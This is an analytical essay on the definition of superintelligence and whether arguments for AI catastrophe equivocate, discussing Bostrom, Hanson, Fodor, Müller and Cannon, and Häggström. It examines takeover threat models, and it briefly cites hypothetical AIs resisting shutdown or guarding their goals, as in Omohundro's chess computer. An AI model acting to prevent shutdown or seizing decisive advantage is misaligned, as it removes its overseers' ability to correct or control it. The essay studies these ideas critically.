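Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is more accurate.) At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

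Whether the thesis takes an afternoon depends on the subject. A philosophy student mostly reads, thinks and writes, but a biology student also waits for cells to grow, and the cells won't hurry because the student does. Suppose that a project is 40 percent thinking and 60 percent waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the whole project becomes

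1 / (0.6 + 0.4/*s*)

times as fast. With *s* = 1,000, that is about 1.67. A ten-year project would take six years and a day and a half, and an infinitely fast thinker would save only the day and a half. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used it to show how little extra processors help when part of a calculation can't be divided among them. It also explains why much faster coding produced only modestly more software releases.

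| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| none | 1,000 | no limit |

The limit disappears for tasks that require no waiting, such as proving theorems, planning, or analysing existing records, and it is very high for programming with quick tests. Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements of this kind. AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and have found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Finding flaws is also the first step in breaking into computers, so Amdahl's law is less reassuring about hacking than about the invention of new drugs.

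A participant in the reading group suggested picturing people who think ten times faster as ordinary people in a world where physics runs ten times slower. Growing crops and smelting metal would take much longer, while e-mail and most office work would go on much as before.

The calculation assumes that a faster thinker runs the same experiments. With more time to plan, it might find a way to skip half of them, which would make the project 3.3 times as fast. It could also run several at once. Some delays would remain, since an astronomer may have to wait for an event that occurs once a decade. Genewein and colleagues expect even digital researchers to wait for experiments, though less when the experiments are simulations. A better computer can speed up a simulation as well as the thinking, but it can't speed up a cell culture.

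Speed superintelligence is clearly coherent, and it is easy to measure in an emulation because a single speed ratio applies to the whole mind. A machine that works differently from a brain has a different ratio on every task. In the persuasion experiments, the AI produced text more than 500 times as fast as the elite debaters, but its lead in changing opinions was less than 5 points out of 100. A measured advantage in speed may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the advantage in results.

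A superintelligence may have a large speed advantage over people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that soon after people work out how to get computers to do a calculation, computers generally do it much faster than people. By Bostrom's figures, computer components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, but a mind built from them might not be faster by the same factor, because it may need many more steps.

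*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence because faster thinking isn't necessarily better thinking. Suppose that researchers running as software double the speed of their computers every two years of their own time. To an outsider, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. If each doubling also requires six months of calendar time to manufacture new chips, the pace can never exceed two doublings a year. That is still extremely fast, but speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. In both cases, the researchers have only ideas that a slower colleague could have had with more time.

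Speed gives a mind more power when its opponents have to react. If a government takes an hour to respond to an attack, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human has the equivalent of about six weeks to prepare its next step. It can use that time only if it has access to something that also responds quickly, such as a computer network.

### Firms, states and science

In his 1998 essay, Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences. He argued that they aren't intellects, and that they perform much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A company could appoint an employee to speak for it, but it would then converse only as well as that employee. Organisations greatly outperform individuals at many tasks, such as designing an airliner, which no single person can do.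 But they at best match individuals at other tasks, so they lack the superiority in virtually every field that his definition requires.

Foresight Institute's *more thoughts on the singularity summit* takes the opposite view, that human societies already prove superintelligence can exist. By 2014 Bostrom had accepted groups of minds as a form of superintelligence, but he had also changed the standard they had to meet. A speed or quality superintelligence has to surpass a human mind, while a collective superintelligence has to surpass "any current cognitive system", which includes the best organisations. No existing firm or state can qualify, because it would have to vastly outperform itself. Bostrom wrote that any existing collective would need very great enhancement to reach this level.

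A participant in the LessWrong reading group found the shift strange. If "superintelligence" refers to different levels of ability in different kinds of entity, it is hard to see what role the concept can play in an argument.

The shift is harmless when people are only sorting systems into types and state the standard they are using. Genewein and colleagues avoid it by requiring any ASI to beat large groups of experts. But in an argument about danger, the shift makes it easy to slide from comparing AI with individuals to comparing it with governments, as an unstated human baseline does. A thousand coordinated copies of an AI model might greatly outperform any individual in virtually every field, and so meet Bostrom's general definition, but still perform worse than a good university.

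People can make the same mistake when they try to reassure others about superintelligence. They may say that humanity has survived living with companies, which are superintelligences in the sense that they surpass individuals. The people who fear superintelligence are thinking of a system that would surpass companies too.

The reading group also noted that organisations have outperformed individuals for centuries without setting off an intelligence explosion, which raises a difficulty for predictions of runaway growth. One participant remarked that Wal-Mart and South Korea can pursue a wider range of goals than any living person, and do so more effectively, but are unlikely to become invincible or improve themselves explosively. So surpassing individuals isn't enough to produce runaway growth. Anyone who expects it from a group of AIs has to identify something the AIs have that organisations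 lack, such as the ability to copy their best member overnight.

### What more minds can do

Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with an imaginary MegaEarth, which has about a million times as many people as Earth. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. He expects that new ideas would come very quickly.

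Phil Goetz, a participant in the reading group, objected that the number of geniuses doesn't limit scientific progress. Using four lists of significant advances, he estimated that advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen about as much. He blamed the difficulty of recognising and spreading good work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of those who replied had done a simple experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and found that each later experiment had to be much more complicated.

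Goetz's estimate is weak evidence for his explanation, because if the people who compile such lists choose about the same number of advances from every period, the number of listed advances per scientist has to fall as science grows. But under either explanation, a million times as many people would make far fewer than a million times as many discoveries.

Coordinating a group also takes effort. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500. Human organisations keep this manageable with layers of managers, who pass on summaries that leave out details. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could need fewer layers, since an AI chief executive could talk to every employee in a fairly literal sense.

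Copies of one model have a different weakness, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each copy's estimate of some quantity has an error with variance 1, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*. The average of *N* copies then has an error variance of

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*.

If *r* is 0.8, a million copies reduce the variance only from 1 to 0.8, whereas two independent human estimators would reduce it to 0.5. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much a group of similar language models can gain from cooperation. They say that the benefit in today's groups often comes from doing many things at once, and that the specialisation is often superficial.

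The collective form is coherent, and evaluators can measure it by giving a group of AIs and a leading organisation the same job. As with any human baseline, they would have to specify the date of the comparison. A group of AIs could plan better than a ministry but still lack the taxes, laws and soldiers that give a state much of its power.

### The animal comparison

The quality form most resembles what people fear. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals. A dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not learn algebra, and a thousand dogs working together wouldn't either. He also points to people who otherwise function well but lack one talent, such as those with congenital amusia, who can't recognise or hum simple tunes. If some talents depend on specialised circuits in the brain, there may be possible talents that no human has.

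The LessWrong discussion gives the example of a "codic cortex", imagined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. This part of a mind would be dedicated to modelling how computer code behaves, much as part of the human brain is dedicated to vision. Programmers already know how to prove that a program is correct, but proofs take so long that they usually write the program first and look for mistakes later. A mind with a codic cortex might notice a mistake in a program as easily as a person notices a face.

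The comparison with animals is complicated because humans have better brains and also inherit what earlier generations learned. Bostrom argues that the brain matters most, since small bands of hunter-gatherers achieve far more than other animals without belonging to a large modern society. But he acknowledges in a footnote that those bands also learn from many earlier generations. Some of the human advantage over chimpanzees may therefore come from collective intelligence.

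### Knowledge and reasoning

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and practised skills) from fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through something new). Two imaginary machines show why the difference matters here. The Librarian reasons about as well as current AI models but has memorised everything humanity will discover in the next 300 years. The Prodigy reasons far better than anyone alive but knows only what people knew in the year 600.

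If a hospital tested both machines today, the Librarian would outperform every doctor, while the Prodigy might not know that germs cause disease. A task-based test would rank the Librarian higher, although its thinking is ordinary and "qualitatively smarter" seems to describe the Prodigy. To find out which one thinks better, an examiner would have to give both the same library, then set problems that no book in it answers.

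In practice the two abilities improve each other, as they did when AlphaGo played against itself. Its network used stored skill to suggest moves, a search through possible continuations improved on them, and the resulting games trained a better network. This loop connects quality to growth only where feedback is as easy to get as it is in Go.

### Defining quality without circularity

Defining superintelligence as "vastly qualitatively smarter" relies on the notion of being smarter, which is what needed explaining. Speed and collective superintelligence avoid this problem because an evaluator can measure speed with a clock and count a collective's members. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) criticizes Bostrom for never giving a quantifiable definition of intelligence, and this criticism applies most strongly to quality superintelligence.

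In Hassabis's sense of "general", people can already carry out any computation if they have enough time and paper. This poses a problem for the obvious repair, which is to say that a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't. A participant in the reading group therefore asked whether quality is just a lot of speed.

Others gave good reasons to think that quality superintelligence isn't just speed. Carrying out a procedure is different from finding the right one. A monkey given an immensely fast computer still wouldn't know how to use it to get the bananas it wanted. The speedup from a better method can also grow with the size of the problem, unlike the speedup from faster hardware. Suppose that a slow method needs *n*² steps to search through *n* items and a clever one needs about *n* log₂ *n*. The clever method is about 100 times as fast with a thousand items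 and about 50,000 times as fast with a million, so no single increase in hardware speed would match both results.

Raw speed alone can add little to a program's ability, as chess shows. A program that checks every line of play has to consider about 30 legal moves in each position. A computer 1,000 times as fast lets it look only about two moves further ahead, one by each player, because those two moves multiply the number of lines to check by about 900 (30 × 30). Genewein and colleagues attribute progress in AI to more efficient search and say that brute force fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess.

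This suggests a definition that isn't circular. An evaluator could compare how long people and a machine take on easy, harder and very hard versions of the same task. If the machine is 1,000 times faster on every version, it has a speed advantage. If its lead keeps growing as the task gets harder, it has a better method, which is a quality advantage. But the evaluator needs results from people, and people never finish the hardest versions, so the test can detect a quality advantage near the human level but can't show how far beyond that level a machine is.

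Quality superintelligence is thus coherent but the hardest form to measure. In an essay for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom wrote that "qualitative" advantages would be harder to predict than gains in speed and memory, but might matter even more. How much power they would confer is equally uncertain. An unknown talent might be as useful as language or only as useful as perfect pitch, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

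### Better equipment

Some critics object that all three forms describe a system that is "super-equipped" rather than superintelligent, because one that works faster, remembers more and runs as many copies still performs the same mental operations as a person. They may add that a machine can explain anything it truly understands to a patient human, so none of its thoughts would be permanently beyond us. They accept that such a system could do terrible damage, but they expect the damage to come from familiar faults at great speed and scale, which engineers can study and correct.

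Genewein and colleagues' account of digital minds gives the objection some support, since most of the advantages they list do concern equipment.

| Advantage of digital minds | What it allows | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | taking in several books within seconds | reading and speaking |
| Fast processing | more reasoning in the same time, in sequence or in parallel | working longer, or hiring help |
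| Large memory | memorising much of the internet and keeping more in view at once | notes and libraries |
| Independence from particular hardware | moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | none |
| Exact copying | backups, and new copies that keep all the original's experience | years of teaching |
| Shared experience | using what one copy learns to train all the others | books and conversation |

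All of these advantages grow with computing power, and humans can't extend their brains in the same way. The last three have no close human equivalent. When an expert surgeon retires, a hospital has to train another for years. If the surgeon were a program, the hospital could start fifty copies the next morning, each remembering every operation. Perhaps no copy would think in a new way, but together they would form a medical profession unlike any before. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to ASI.

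More equipment doesn't always help. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and a notebook doesn't fully make up for this, because the items have to interact in the mind. One reading-group participant speculated that a mind might compare its items in every possible order. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways and nine in 362,880, so nearly doubling the capacity would multiply the work by about 3,000. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that humans form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to learn to summarise, so it may not develop the same abstractions.

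The claim that a machine could explain everything to us depends on the words "in principle". A person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 550 years to finish a proof of ten million pages. Nobody would ever follow the whole argument, but a proof-checking program could confirm that every step was correct, so it would be odd to call the proof noise.

The objection does succeed against one common inference. Evidence that machines are faster, or can run as many copies, doesn't show that they will have thoughts no human could grasp. Arguing that people can't supervise such a system because its ideas would be incomprehensible therefore requires evidence of quality superintelligence, though evidence of speed or collective superintelligence is enough to argue that people would be too slow or too few to supervise it.

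### From one form to another

If, as Bostrom claims, each form of superintelligence could produce the others, these distinctions would matter less in the long run. A fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better one. A large group could do the same research in parallel, and a cleverer mind could invent faster computers. Evidence for any one form would then be indirect evidence for the other two.

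But none of the definitions includes this claim. A sped-up chimpanzee can't design a better mind however long it has, so the first system must already be good enough at designing minds. It also needs hardware, time, and either permission or a way to proceed without it.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) leaves out these conditions. It argues that an AGI could achieve all three forms, that AGI and superintelligence are therefore the same thing, and that the debate about how quickly one would follow the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". A hard takeoff is a very rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. But an AGI that could become superintelligent may not be superintelligent yet, and a definition can't determine how long the change takes. For example, if a fast emulation needs a new data centre to run a thousand copies of itself, it can't become a collective until the data centre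 is built.

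## The sceptics' reply: what a task-based definition leaves out

A sceptic can accept a task-based definition of superintelligence and still reject the argument for catastrophe, because the argument also needs claims about growth and power. In short form it runs:

1. People will probably build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could keep growing in ability without a clear limit and could gain a decisive strategic advantage.
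3. So people will probably build a system that could do both.

The conclusion follows if "superintelligence" means the same thing in both premises, but each premise is easiest to defend using a different meaning of the word.

| Sense used throughout | "People will probably build one" | "It could grow without clear limit and gain decisive advantage" |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based: far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | rising test scores are evidence for it | needs evidence of its own |
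| Strong: also capable of open-ended growth and decisive advantage | test scores are not enough | true by definition |

Someone who defends the forecast with test scores, and then defends the claim about growth by appealing to the definition of "superintelligence", has changed the word's meaning. Several critics have accused Bostrom and his allies of something like this, though the critics disagree about which meanings are involved.

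### A theory of betterness

The economist Robin Hanson made the charge as a joke in his essay "The Betterness Explosion" (dated 21 June 2011 in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*). Hanson imagines somebody who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds, he is so much better at everything that he could take over the world. The story is silly because "better" is only a word for whatever people approve of. A better joke and a better bridge share no quality that anyone could learn to add. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same, a name for doing well on average at many mental tasks, so there is no single thing to improve.

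One reader objected that teacups, cars and planets obviously share no mechanism that makes them good, whereas the skills that make up intelligence might. Evidence since 2011 somewhat supports this objection, because larger networks with more training data have improved at many different tasks together. But according to Oldenburg and colleagues, people who think intelligence is one capacity see steady gains from scale as convergence on a universal algorithm, while those who think it is many capacities see a series of improvements on particular benchmarks.

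The growth claim doesn't require intelligence to be a precise quantity. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Its example is a Sumerian merchant who predicts, shortly after the invention of writing, that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. Knowledge isn't a single quantity either, yet his prediction would have been roughly right. But it would have been right because written ideas help people find more ideas, and anyone who makes the same prediction about AI has to show a similar connection.

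In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks. But he doubts there will be a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources outgrows everyone else within weeks. He argues that if better software makes it easier to write software, it does so for everybody, and the project gains a lead only if the effect is much stronger inside it than outside. Hanson compares people who expect such an explosion to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who might then picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

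So Hanson accepts the forecast in the task-based sense but rejects the claim about advantage. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that claim publicly in June 2011. Yudkowsky defended the motion, recorded in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry did. They were not arguing about the meaning of a word, which counts in the defenders' favour.

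### Fodor's three meanings

James Fodor's critique of *Superintelligence* is closer to a standard charge of equivocation. He finds three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He then judges how plausible four steps in Bostrom's argument are under each conception.

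| Step in the argument | Many human abilities | One quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | highly unlikely | likely | unclear |
| All six superpowers | highly likely | highly unlikely | highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals, such as maximising paperclips | highly unlikely | unclear | likely |
| Goals that never change | unlikely | unclear | likely |

No column has every step rated as likely. Fodor concedes that the ratings are vague and subjective, and some look too confident. But his account of rapid growth identifies a gap in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom can say that a superintelligence would be good at building AI because building AI is one of the tasks humans do. In that claim, "intelligence" covers many abilities. His further claim that intelligence would then grow in proportion to itself seems to require a single quantity. Fodor argues that if intelligence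 is a mixture of separate skills, there is no single variable to put into the equation.

In the discussion of Fodor's critique, one reader replied that an AI could improve several variables at once. Fodor answered that this significantly weakens the argument for rapid growth, and that Bostrom needs reasons to think a few factors drive many abilities, because the possibility alone isn't enough.

The reader is right about the mathematics. Suppose that an AI's skill at writing programs is *P* and its skill at testing ideas is *T*. Better tests help it improve its programming, and better programs help it improve its testing:

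d*P*/d*t* = *aT* and d*T*/d*t* = *bP*

Both skills then eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(*ab*), although neither is "intelligence". If *a* is 0.4 a year and *b* is 0.1, the rate is 0.2, or about 22 percent growth a year. But if better programs do nothing for testing, *b* is zero, so *T* stays constant and *P* rises by the same amount each year. Exponential growth therefore depends on whether the skills reinforce one another, however many there are. Fodor is right that Bostrom needs to give evidence that they do.

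### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) give the best-known philosophical version of the charge in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the argument for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, from two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

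Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The premises then don't combine, so the argument is invalid. The suspect argument about tasks has the same structure, though its shift in meaning concerns growth and power rather than goals.

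The sceptics try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds and act on the result, so a system that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is the doubtful one. AlphaZero is superb at finding means to its goal, but it has no information about anything outside the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more hardware, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to switch it off. Müller and Cannon reply that to realise this, the computer has to look beyond chess and consider what else matters to winning. They compare a foot soldier,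 who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can widen its view like the general could not also ask whether winning at chess is worth it. For example, a Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

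Cannon sought criticism of the paper on an online forum in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, where the first premise is that artificial superintelligence is "possible", not that it is a realistic prospect. In the discussion, the authors stressed that they were questioning the risk of extinction, not danger in general. Their paper grants that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

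Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He also finds the complaint that some thoughts aren't "accessible" to the machine ambiguous, since "accessible" could mean that the machine can consider a thought or that it can come to accept it. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad. It might not accept that conclusion, because intelligence also helps a thinker avoid false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, is false for this player.

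Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely change its final goal. Suppose that an AI that wants paperclips considers caring about ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by the number of paperclips that would result, because it has no other standard. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would decline. An exception would be if a stronger AI promised it an enormous, permanent heap of paperclips for switching, and threatened to destroy it and every paperclip otherwise. Switching would then serve its original goal better than refusing.

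All this assumes that no moral truth would determine how the machine acts. Häggström gives three conditions under which one would: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. He doubts that all three hold, but admits that if they do, most of his reasoning fails. He also admits that his defence of stable goals is a little circular. He concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe, since morality could require replacing them with something that experiences more pleasure.

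A task-based definition helps Häggström because it specifies performance and leaves motives open. A system could write better moral philosophy than any human without caring about any of it, much as a swindler can understand what his victims consider fair. "Far better than humans at virtually all tasks, including ethical reasoning" can therefore mean the same thing in both of Müller and Cannon's premises. Under this definition, the orthogonality thesis becomes a claim about very broad minds, and the human evidence for it is mixed, since some brilliant moral reasoners behave badly and others reform. The thesis also covers only which combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to a "switcheroo" that moves from this theoretical possibility to an overstated chance of hostile AI.

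Häggström answers the charge about goals, but his reply is less successful on power. He says that a sufficiently high level of instrumental intelligence is just what an AI needs to turn the world into paperclips, because instrumental intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals. That makes success part of the definition. If "sufficiently high" means high enough to defeat everyone who objects, then the forecast that people will build such a system concerns superintelligence in the strong sense, and victories at Go or mathematics don't establish it. Readers still need a reason to think that a system superior at tasks could overcome opposition.

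### Arguing for growth and advantage separately

Defenders can fairly reply that a definition needn't contain everything its user goes on to claim. Seismologists define an earthquake without mentioning deaths, then argue from the strength of the shaking and the quality of the concrete that an earthquake under a particular city would kill people. Nobody accuses them of equivocation. Including deaths would make the definition worse, because a strong tremor in an empty desert would no longer count as an earthquake.

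Bostrom's book follows this pattern. He defines superintelligence by cognitive performance in the second chapter and describes its three forms in the third. Later chapters ask how quickly a system might go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate, which abilities would give the system power, and what it might want. Readers may find any of these chapters unconvincing. Hanson, for example, complains that the book never really argues that a sudden local explosion is likely and mostly assumes that readers already think so. His objection is that a premise lacks support, and it would be just as serious if Bostrom had never used the word "intelligence".

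Bostrom's growth claim is also more modest than critics sometimes suggest. MIRI points out that he offers his equations "for illustration only" and calls the single scale of intelligence a simplification. In one example, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, but Bostrom adds that this wouldn't happen, because improvement would get harder as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not before. The argument for catastrophe only needs growth to continue until a system could overpower everyone.

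MIRI divides what Bostrom has to show about growth into five questions:

- Will the first superintelligence come from AI systems that improve themselves?
- If so, how much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
- Will the gains in that ability speed up, or will they repeatedly stall?
- Will they carry over to the other abilities that matter, or leave those far behind?
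- How long will it all take: decades, months or hours?

A task-based definition answers none of these.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers showed how to state the growth argument without the disputed word "intelligence". In the passage that MIRI quotes, he refers instead to programming ability and a set of specific reasoning abilities. He argues that people can plausibly create systems that program better than people do, and that those systems can create systems that program better still. Programming ability plausibly goes together with the reasoning abilities, so unless something gets in the way, those abilities will "explode" too.

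This removes the problem that worried Fodor, since nothing has to add up to a single quantity. Critics can also challenge each claim separately. The claim that abilities go together is especially important, because a correlation doesn't measure how large an effect is. If every doubling of an AI's programming ability improved its planning by 5 percent, the two would always rise together. Yet after ten doublings, the AI would be 1,024 times better at programming and only about 1.6 times better at planning. An explosion in programming ability would then do little to improve planning, which a takeover might depend on.

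Chalmers's version still doesn't mention power, or whether the system is an agent. Phrases such as "a superintelligence could gain an advantage" suggest a single being with aims of its own, which a task-based definition doesn't require. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* argues that intelligence is a resource for solving problems, and that even superintelligent-level AI could be a manageable pool of services that people train, test and apply. On this view, self-improvement only means that AI does more and more of the tasks in AI research. It adds that powerful agents are possible but of surprisingly little value compared with the alternatives. Companies have since built many agents, which counts against that forecast. The distinction still holds, though, because a pool of services with no aims of its own could fully meet the AI Futures Project's definition.

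### A test for equivocation

Equivocation and an unstated premise can look identical on the page, since in both cases the conclusion doesn't follow from what the writer has said. A reader can tell them apart by replacing "superintelligence" with its full definition wherever it appears, then checking whether the tasks, the human baseline and the margin are the same in every step. If one of these changes and the writer doesn't connect the old version to the new, there or elsewhere, the writer has equivocated. If they all stay the same but a step is missing, the argument has an unstated premise. If the writer states the premise but gives no evidence for it, the argument is honest but may be weak.

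Müller and Cannon quote the classic passage on the subject, which the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, he argues, so the machine could design even better ones. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

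The tasks stay the same, and machine design is one of them, but the baseline is less secure. Good compares the machine with any one man, but large teams design advanced computers and AI systems. A machine could far surpass every engineer at a company and still be worse at design than the company as a whole. It might then be unable to improve on the company's best product, which is the machine itself. The step works only if the baseline becomes the whole team. Read literally, then, the passage does shift its baseline, but defining the machine as better than any group of people easily fixes this.

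Growth is a different problem, because the improvements may shrink even if each machine can design a better one. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10 percent better and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better successor, as Good says, but all the gains together come to about 21 percent. If each gain is instead 10 percent, the fiftieth redesign is more than 100 times as good as the original. Good needs a premise that rules out the shrinking series, but he leaves it unstated and writes "unquestionably" without giving evidence. Later writers have stated the premise, and Yudkowsky made this issue the central question of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In the abstract, which *New report* reproduces, he calls it the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

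A passage in MIRI's reply to Davis is harder to judge. Davis wrote that running faster only saves time. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over people is that they interpret sensory data and assess hypotheses a million times faster. They could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. Technology that would have taken humanity tens of thousands of years could be "ours by Tuesday". MIRI argues that someone sent a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted might come to dominate that world, so machines that gain millennia on us should worry us.

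This passage moves from interpreting data and assessing hypotheses, which are forms of thinking, to making technological advances, which also requires people or machines to build things and wait for results. If waiting takes up even 1 percent of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 100, so three months produce at most 25 years of progress, not 250,000. The comparison with the time traveller also leaves out this work, because the traveller arrives with equipment that the fast scientists would still have to build.

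If MIRI had written only the main text, this would be equivocation between thinking and technological progress. But in a note to the passage, MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough needs a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than the speed of thought, and people could then monitor progress more easily. MIRI therefore knows that the argument is missing the premise that physical work won't hold the scientists back much, and declines to assert it with confidence.

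Earlier in the reply, MIRI invites a more serious confusion by suggesting that "intelligence" is as good a word as any for the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or on the details of one's surroundings. Anyone may define the word that way, but a high score on a test of mathematics or forecasting is then no longer direct evidence of intelligence, because such tests measure capability rather than power.

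### What the linking premises cost

Invented probabilities show how much the suspect argument loses when its premises are separate. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that people will build a superintelligence in the task-based sense by some date. If they do, the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will be capable of open-ended growth. If it is, there is a 40 percent chance that it could also gain a decisive advantage. The probability of all three is

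0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

Someone who equivocates would report the first number, 90 percent, as the probability of the conclusion, which is five times the correct figure. A stronger definition doesn't raise the correct figure. If "superintelligence" includes growth and decisive advantage, the probability that people will build one is itself 18 percent.

Each number after the first is conditional on the earlier ones, so the calculation doesn't assume that the three are independent. But it counts only one route to danger. A system might gain a decisive advantage without open-ended growth, for instance because its owner ran a million copies. If the chance of that is 10 percent when growth doesn't happen, it adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, for a total of 22.5 percent. For a catastrophe to follow, the system, or whoever controls it, would also have to use its capacity for decisive advantage in a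 catastrophic way. The dispute about goals concerns how likely that is. If the chance is one half, the total falls to about 11 percent. Few people would accept an 11 percent chance of catastrophe from any other technology, so the argument still matters even though separating the premises makes it more modest.

Separating the steps also shows which evidence would change the result. Even if new test scores made task superiority certain, the original 18 percent would rise only to 20. Doubling the chance of decisive advantage, from 40 to 80 percent, would raise the result to 36 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they treat capability thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient" for transformative effects. They would assign much lower probabilities to the later steps than this forecaster does, and another victory over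 human experts in law or medicine would give them little reason to change their minds. A victory over human experts at AI research would give them more reason, because it bears on growth as well as on the list of tasks.

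## AI research as the task that could restore open-ended growth

A task-based definition of superintelligence doesn't mention growth, but AI research may be one of the tasks it covers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) based his argument for an intelligence explosion on this task. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

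Good's machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, which include AI research. If a system only has to beat people at "virtually all" tasks, AI research could be one of the exceptions, and a system that excelled at law, medicine and accounting might be no use for building its successor. Conversely, a system that excelled only at AI research could start the process Good described, although it would fail every definition that requires breadth. A definition meant to support a claim about growth therefore has to name AI research, with its own baseline and margin.

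The argument also depends on Good's unstated premise that improved machines get better at finding further improvements at least as fast as those improvements become harder to find. Economists have since expressed this comparison as a number that researchers can try to estimate.

### Milestones for automated research

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes three milestones for AI research on the way to ASI:

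- An automated coder can do all the coding at a leading AI project, replacing its entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the project's research and development, which makes its human researchers obsolete.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the project's median researcher.

The automated coder and the superhuman researcher have to replace whole staffs, so they avoid the weakness in Good's comparison with any one man. Separating coding from research also makes sense, because a company that automated only its coding would still have to wait for people to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

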